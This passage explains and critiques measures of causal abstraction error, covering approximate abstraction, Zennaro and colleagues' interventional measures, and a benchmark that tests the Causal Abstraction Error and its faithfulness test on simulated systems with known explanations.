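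Ablation removes the supposed variable to test whether the network depends on it. Whether changing the variable can control the output is a separate test, and the carry passed one and apparently failed the other. A large drop in accuracy would show that the network relies on the removed directions, but not that it uses them as the algorithm describes. A small drop could mean that the network doesn't use them, that it has a second copy of the variable, or that later layers compensate for the removal. Ablation also can't test the proposed algorithm when the network doesn't perform the task at all, as with gender and verb number, because there is no correct performance to disrupt.

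## Which measures catch a wrong explanation when the right one is known?

Very few coarse models in science are exact abstractions. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas, yet engineers rely on it. Researchers therefore need a measure of how wrong such a model is, and they need to check that bad explanations score badly on it. They can test the measure on simulated systems whose correct explanation is known.

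### Worst-case and average error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory of exact abstraction to imperfect models. In an exact abstraction, the two routes around the square lead to the same high-level state. For other models, they measure how far apart the routes end:

error = maximum, over interventions i and outside influences u, of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i))).

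The models and maps are the same as in the exact definition, and d is a distance between high-level states. The modeller chooses d and can give no weight to a variable they don't care about. If the error is at most α, H is an α-approximate abstraction of L. When α = 0, this is the exact definition.

Taking the maximum is demanding. As Beckers and colleagues point out, one way to set a room's average temperature is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest. Suppose a coarse model predicts that when the average is 21 °C, a thermometer on the desk will read 21 °C. With invented figures:

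| How the room reaches an average of 21 °C | Share of cases | Thermometer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| well-mixed air | 0.900 | 21 °C | 0 |
| warm air near the ceiling | 0.099 | 19 °C | 2 |
| one scorching corner, the rest near freezing | 0.001 | 1 °C | 20 |

The worst-case error is 20 degrees, although a heater with a fan would almost never cause it. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights each low-level intervention by the probability that it underlies the high-level one. The average here is about 0.22 degrees. Another version is the probability of an error above a chosen size, which is 10% for errors of at least 1 degree. Both versions still take the maximum over high-level interventions, so good predictions at 21 °C can't offset bad ones at 30 °C.

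An average is reasonable for someone who knows how the heater works, but it is less useful to a doctor who doesn't know whether a drug raises HDL or LDL and so has to guess the weights.

Errors can also grow when we abstract from a detailed model. Beckers and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as an approximation followed by an abstraction. We first pretend that particles collide without friction, then replace their energies with a temperature. If the abstraction comes first and is exact, a later approximation with error α leaves a total error of at most α. In the other order, a small low-level error can become a large high-level one. For example, a detailed model of the 99 voters with one wrong vote may give the wrong election result. Some approximate abstractions can't be divided into two such steps.

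### Four ways around the square

The consistency error and the information loss from Zennaro and colleagues start with an intervention on the detailed model, f. The same researchers define two more measures that start with an intervention on the coarse model, g. The table lists each measure's steps in the order they happen. An upward arrow means coarse-graining, and a downward arrow means spreading each macro-state's probability evenly over its micro-states. The last column shows the result of applying each measure to the ambiguous grouping {1,2,3}, {4} in the modified four-state system.

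| Measure | Routes compared | Error |
|---|---|---|
| interventional consistency (IC) | f ↑ and ↑ g | 0.20 |
| interventional information loss (IIL) | f and ↑ g ↓ | 0.30 |
| interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | g and ↓ f ↑ | 0 |
| interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | g ↓ and ↓ f | 0.06 |

For simplicity, the distance here is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, instead of the Jensen–Shannon distance that Zennaro and colleagues use. Each error is for the worst starting state, which is state 3 for both IC and IIL. From state 3, the true probabilities of moving to states 1 to 4 are 0.15, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30. The coarse model gives a probability of 0.10 for leaving the group, but the true probability is 0.30, so IC is 0.20. Spread back over the micro-states, the coarse prediction is 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, so IIL is 0.30.

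ISIL is zero because it spreads {1,2,3} evenly over its three members before running the detailed model. The chances of leaving are 0, 0 and 30%, which average to the 10% that the coarse model predicts. Effective information uses coarse matrices built by this same averaging, so ISIL is zero for all of them, however ambiguous the grouping. A measure can detect ambiguity only if it compares the predictions for each micro-state before averaging the errors. The errors for states 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which can't cancel.

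Zennaro and colleagues prove that IIL is at least as large as IC and ISC, and that both of these are at least as large as ISIL. ISIL can still suit a laboratory that wants to check its coarse model's predictions against a more detailed model, if an even mix of micro-states is realistic.

The choice of interventions matters as much as the choice of measure. In one simulation, Zennaro and colleagues looked for the best map between a detailed and a coarse model of lung cancer, to predict the effect of changing a person's environment. When they minimised the worst error over every causal intervention, the two models' predictions of this effect differed by 0.22 to 0.28. When they minimised it only over interventions on each variable's direct causes, the predictions differed by 0.12 to 0.18. The differences were larger with the wider set because the map had to compromise to fit interventions that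 nobody planned to make.

Testing variables one at a time can also miss errors. A coarse model in which the hall lamp comes on at random passes any test that sets only one of the two switches, so detecting the error requires a test that sets both.

### Ten systems with known explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tests more than thirty measures on ten systems. For each system, the researchers wrote a detailed simulation, an accepted high-level explanation and a map between the two, then altered the explanation in several ways to make it wrong. They were partly responding to a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor and failed to recover how it was organised.

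| System | Detailed model | Explanation | One way of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gas | 128 interacting particles | ideal gas law | wrong power of temperature |
| predators and prey | individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | prey breed 1.5 times as fast in the equations |
| heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | heat equation | no diffusion |
| heat in two dimensions | vibrating lattice | heat equation | diffusion 10 times too fast |
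| magnet | atoms with spins | Ising model | double the coupling between spins |
| small transformer | network weights | program that ranks numbers | reversed ranks |
| fly embryo | genes in six cells | a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | cells that aren't neighbours |
| adder | single wires | two-bit addition | OR in place of XOR |
| half-adder | transistor voltages | logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
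| MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor | transistors | instructions | one bit stuck at 0 |

The measures belong to four families. Observational measures compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs, for example by their average squared difference. Functional measures compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic and representational measures include probes and the information bottleneck. Causal measures compare the two models under interventions, including interventions on variables between input and output.

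### The Causal Abstraction Error

The researchers also propose their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). Each trial intervenes on both models in matching ways and measures the distance between the high-level prediction and the coarse-grained outcome of the simulation. CAE is the average over trials:

CAE = average of D(prediction of the explanation, coarse-grained outcome of the system).

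There are two ways to pick the interventions. The top-down version draws a high-level intervention and then a random micro-state that realises it. The bottom-up version draws a low-level intervention and uses the map to find its high-level match. Both average errors rather than effects, so both detect ambiguity. For the grouping {1,2,3}, {4}, with the same distance as before, the top-down version gives 0.067 and the bottom-up version gives 0.1. They differ because the top-down version sets state 4 in half the trials and the bottom-up version in a quarter. If every possible intervention has some chance of being selected, the two versions are zero in the same cases.

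CAE can catch errors like the one with the two switches because a trial may set one variable or several at once. It also handles continuous variables, while the measures from Zennaro and colleagues work only with variables that have a finite number of values. When one abstraction follows another and the sampling is compatible across levels, the error of the combined abstraction is at most the sum of the two separate errors. The benchmark paper lists this as another advantage of CAE, but Zennaro and colleagues prove the same inequality for all four of their measures.

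CAE's main novelty is a *faithfulness test*. An explanation usually leaves out some low-level variables, implying that they don't matter. In some trials, CAE therefore also sets the omitted variables to random values. This changes nothing in the high-level model, so the error rises if the simulation's outcome shifts. Earlier measures mostly didn't test the modeller's choice of relevant variables.

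This test is stricter than the theory of exact transformations. That theory lets a modeller link a drug directly to stroke and leave out blood pressure, as long as nobody sets blood pressure directly. The same model would fail a faithfulness test that set blood pressure at random. The benchmark avoids such failures by letting the modeller declare some variables internal, which exempts them from the test. This is sensible, but the result then depends on the modeller's judgement about which omitted variables should be tested.

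### Six faults that ordinary data can't reveal

In the first round, the researchers scored every measure on every valid and broken explanation. After seeing the scores, they decided that a good measure should give valid explanations at most 0.10 and broken ones at least 0.15. Many measures dropped out because they work only for certain kinds of system. Both versions of the information bottleneck gave high errors even to valid explanations, while some others missed many of the broken ones. The causal abstraction measures best separated valid explanations from broken ones.

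The second round used six small models. In each, the wrong explanation gives the right output in normal operation:

| Fault | What the system does | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. omitted resource | a resource also scales the final number of prey | only the starting populations matter |
| 2. hidden backup path | y is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of a and b is 1 | y copies m |
| 3. wrong intermediate value | m = 2x and z = m + 3 | m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3 |
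| 4. false link | m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5 |
| 5. unreachable state | y is on when m is 2 or 3 | y is on when m is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 6. missing link | m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2 |

In the third case, z is 2x + 3 in both the system and the explanation, so comparing inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. Setting m to 6 can, because z is then 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. In the fifth case, m is always 0 or 2 unless someone intervenes, so the wrong explanation would do no harm to a person who will never set m to 1.

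No observational, functional or information-theoretic measure detected these faults consistently. CAE detected all six, but without the faithfulness test it missed the first two.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) did worse, but it is unclear which faults it caught. According to the paper's text, it caught only the false link and the unreachable state, but the definitions suggest that it should miss the unreachable state and catch the missing link. An interchange intervention copies values from real runs, in which m is never 1, so it cannot test the unreachable state. Copying m from another run changes y in the system but not in the explanation, which should reveal the missing link. The text may have swapped the numbers of the last two faults, which would explain the discrepancy.

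On either account, IIA missed four of the six cases. It doesn't intervene on the omitted variables in the first two. In the third, copying m from a run with a different x gives the same z in both models, and IIA doesn't test whether m is right. A network could therefore pass an interchange test even if the proposed algorithm is wrong about an intermediate value or leaves out a second route to the answer.

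### How the hidden path escapes

The second fault shows why the faithfulness test needs random values. The explanation is a chain in which x sets m and m sets y, and it leaves out two variables, a and b. In the broken version, the system computes

y = m OR (a XOR b),

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

1. In normal operation, a and b are both 0. Their XOR is 0, so y equals m, as the explanation predicts.
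2. Setting x or m changes nothing about a and b. The prediction is still right, and every test limited to the variables in the explanation succeeds.
3. Setting a to 1 while m is 0 makes the XOR 1, so y is 1. The explanation predicts 0, and the fault is visible.
4. Setting both a and b to 1 makes the XOR 0 again and hides the fault.
5. If m is 1, y is 1 whatever a and b are, so these trials reveal nothing.

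A tester would miss the path by switching on all the omitted variables together, or by examining only cases where m is 1. If m, a and b are all random, a quarter of the trials reveal the fault. A tester would then miss it about 6% of the time with ten trials and almost never with thirty.

The evidence for the faithfulness test comes mainly from the first two faults, which the researchers designed for it. At most two of the ten larger systems have any omitted variables to test. The test can also be too strict. In the model with the unreachable state, random changes to omitted variables sometimes pushed the system into states it would never reach on its own. This raised the error of the valid explanation and made it harder to distinguish from the broken one.

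### How many interventions are enough?

For most systems, 30 interventions were enough for CAE to separate valid from broken explanations nearly every time. The gas needed more because its simulated measurements vary a lot. Those 30 interventions produce only one score, and the statistical test compares many scores for a valid explanation with many for a broken one. Someone with a single unproven explanation has no valid version to compare it with, so they must decide what score is low enough.

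The number of interventions needed to catch a wrong explanation also depends on how often the explanation goes wrong. One test used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The program ranked the numbers in a list, and the wrong explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it should have had the lowest. With distinct random numbers, this happens on average in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. As this rate predicts, the number of interventions needed rose in proportion to the length, from 2 to 15, and not with the transformer's complexity.

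It takes about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in a fraction p of trials, or about 3,000 trials for an error that occurs once in a thousand. Such an error also barely affects an average. If the distance is 1 in those rare trials and 0 in the rest, CAE is 0.001, far below the 0.10 cutoff for validity. The largest error found is therefore also worth checking when rare failures could be serious.

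For less extreme faults, the size of the error is informative. At low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure from volume and temperature with an error of 0.023. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the particles' size and attraction, had an error of 0.014. It also stayed accurate at higher densities than the ideal gas law did, but above a certain density both failed completely. Changing the power of temperature in the ideal gas law from its correct value of 1 increased the error, which reached about 0.7 at a power of 0.5.

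The smallest differences are less reliable. The paper describes the van der Waals equation as slightly better in most conditions at low density, but its results show this for only one of the three quantities. The ideal gas law predicted volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044) better. Each value comes from only 10 samples, so these differences may be noise.

### What the benchmark leaves untested

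The researchers built every map by hand, and CAE scores a map only together with the two models it connects. A low CAE alone doesn't rule out contrived maps like those that let an untrained network pass an interchange test. Requiring separate blocks of variables, testing omitted variables and setting several variables at once make such maps harder to build, but the researchers acknowledge that they remain possible. The same researchers chose the systems, the faults and the new measure. For future versions, they suggest blind evaluations and systems contributed by others.

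All the high-level models are deterministic. When the researchers add noise to a simulation, they count the explanation as broken, even though a coarse model that gave the right probabilities might be good. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover claims such as "a medium total gives a 0.3 chance of heart disease". It also hardly tests ambiguous macro-variables such as total cholesterol, where two ways of producing the same value have different effects. None of the six small faults is of this kind. The nearest case among the larger systems is a version of the predator–prey simulation in which the animals' positions matter but the equations contain only their total numbers.

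CAE also needs a detailed system on which someone can run any intervention, which is possible with neural networks and simulations but not with economies or patients. *Neural Causal Abstractions* notes that researchers usually have neither the detailed model nor the coarse one, only limited data from which to learn an abstraction.

The benchmark also does not directly test causal emergence. The paper cites the 2013 article by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi in its introduction, but effective information (EI) is not among the measures it scores. The information bottleneck's poor results are little evidence about EI, because the bottleneck measures a trade-off between compression and prediction. EI would also need some adaptation before the benchmark could test it, because it scores a coarse transition matrix without checking that matrix against the system. In the fly embryo, the correct rule is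 that the gene is on when the signal is on, and one of the broken rules is that the gene is on when the signal is off. Both rules map two causes one-to-one onto two effects, so both have an EI of 1 bit. Hoel's theory would not select the reversed rule, but only because it calculates the coarse matrix from the micro level before scoring it.
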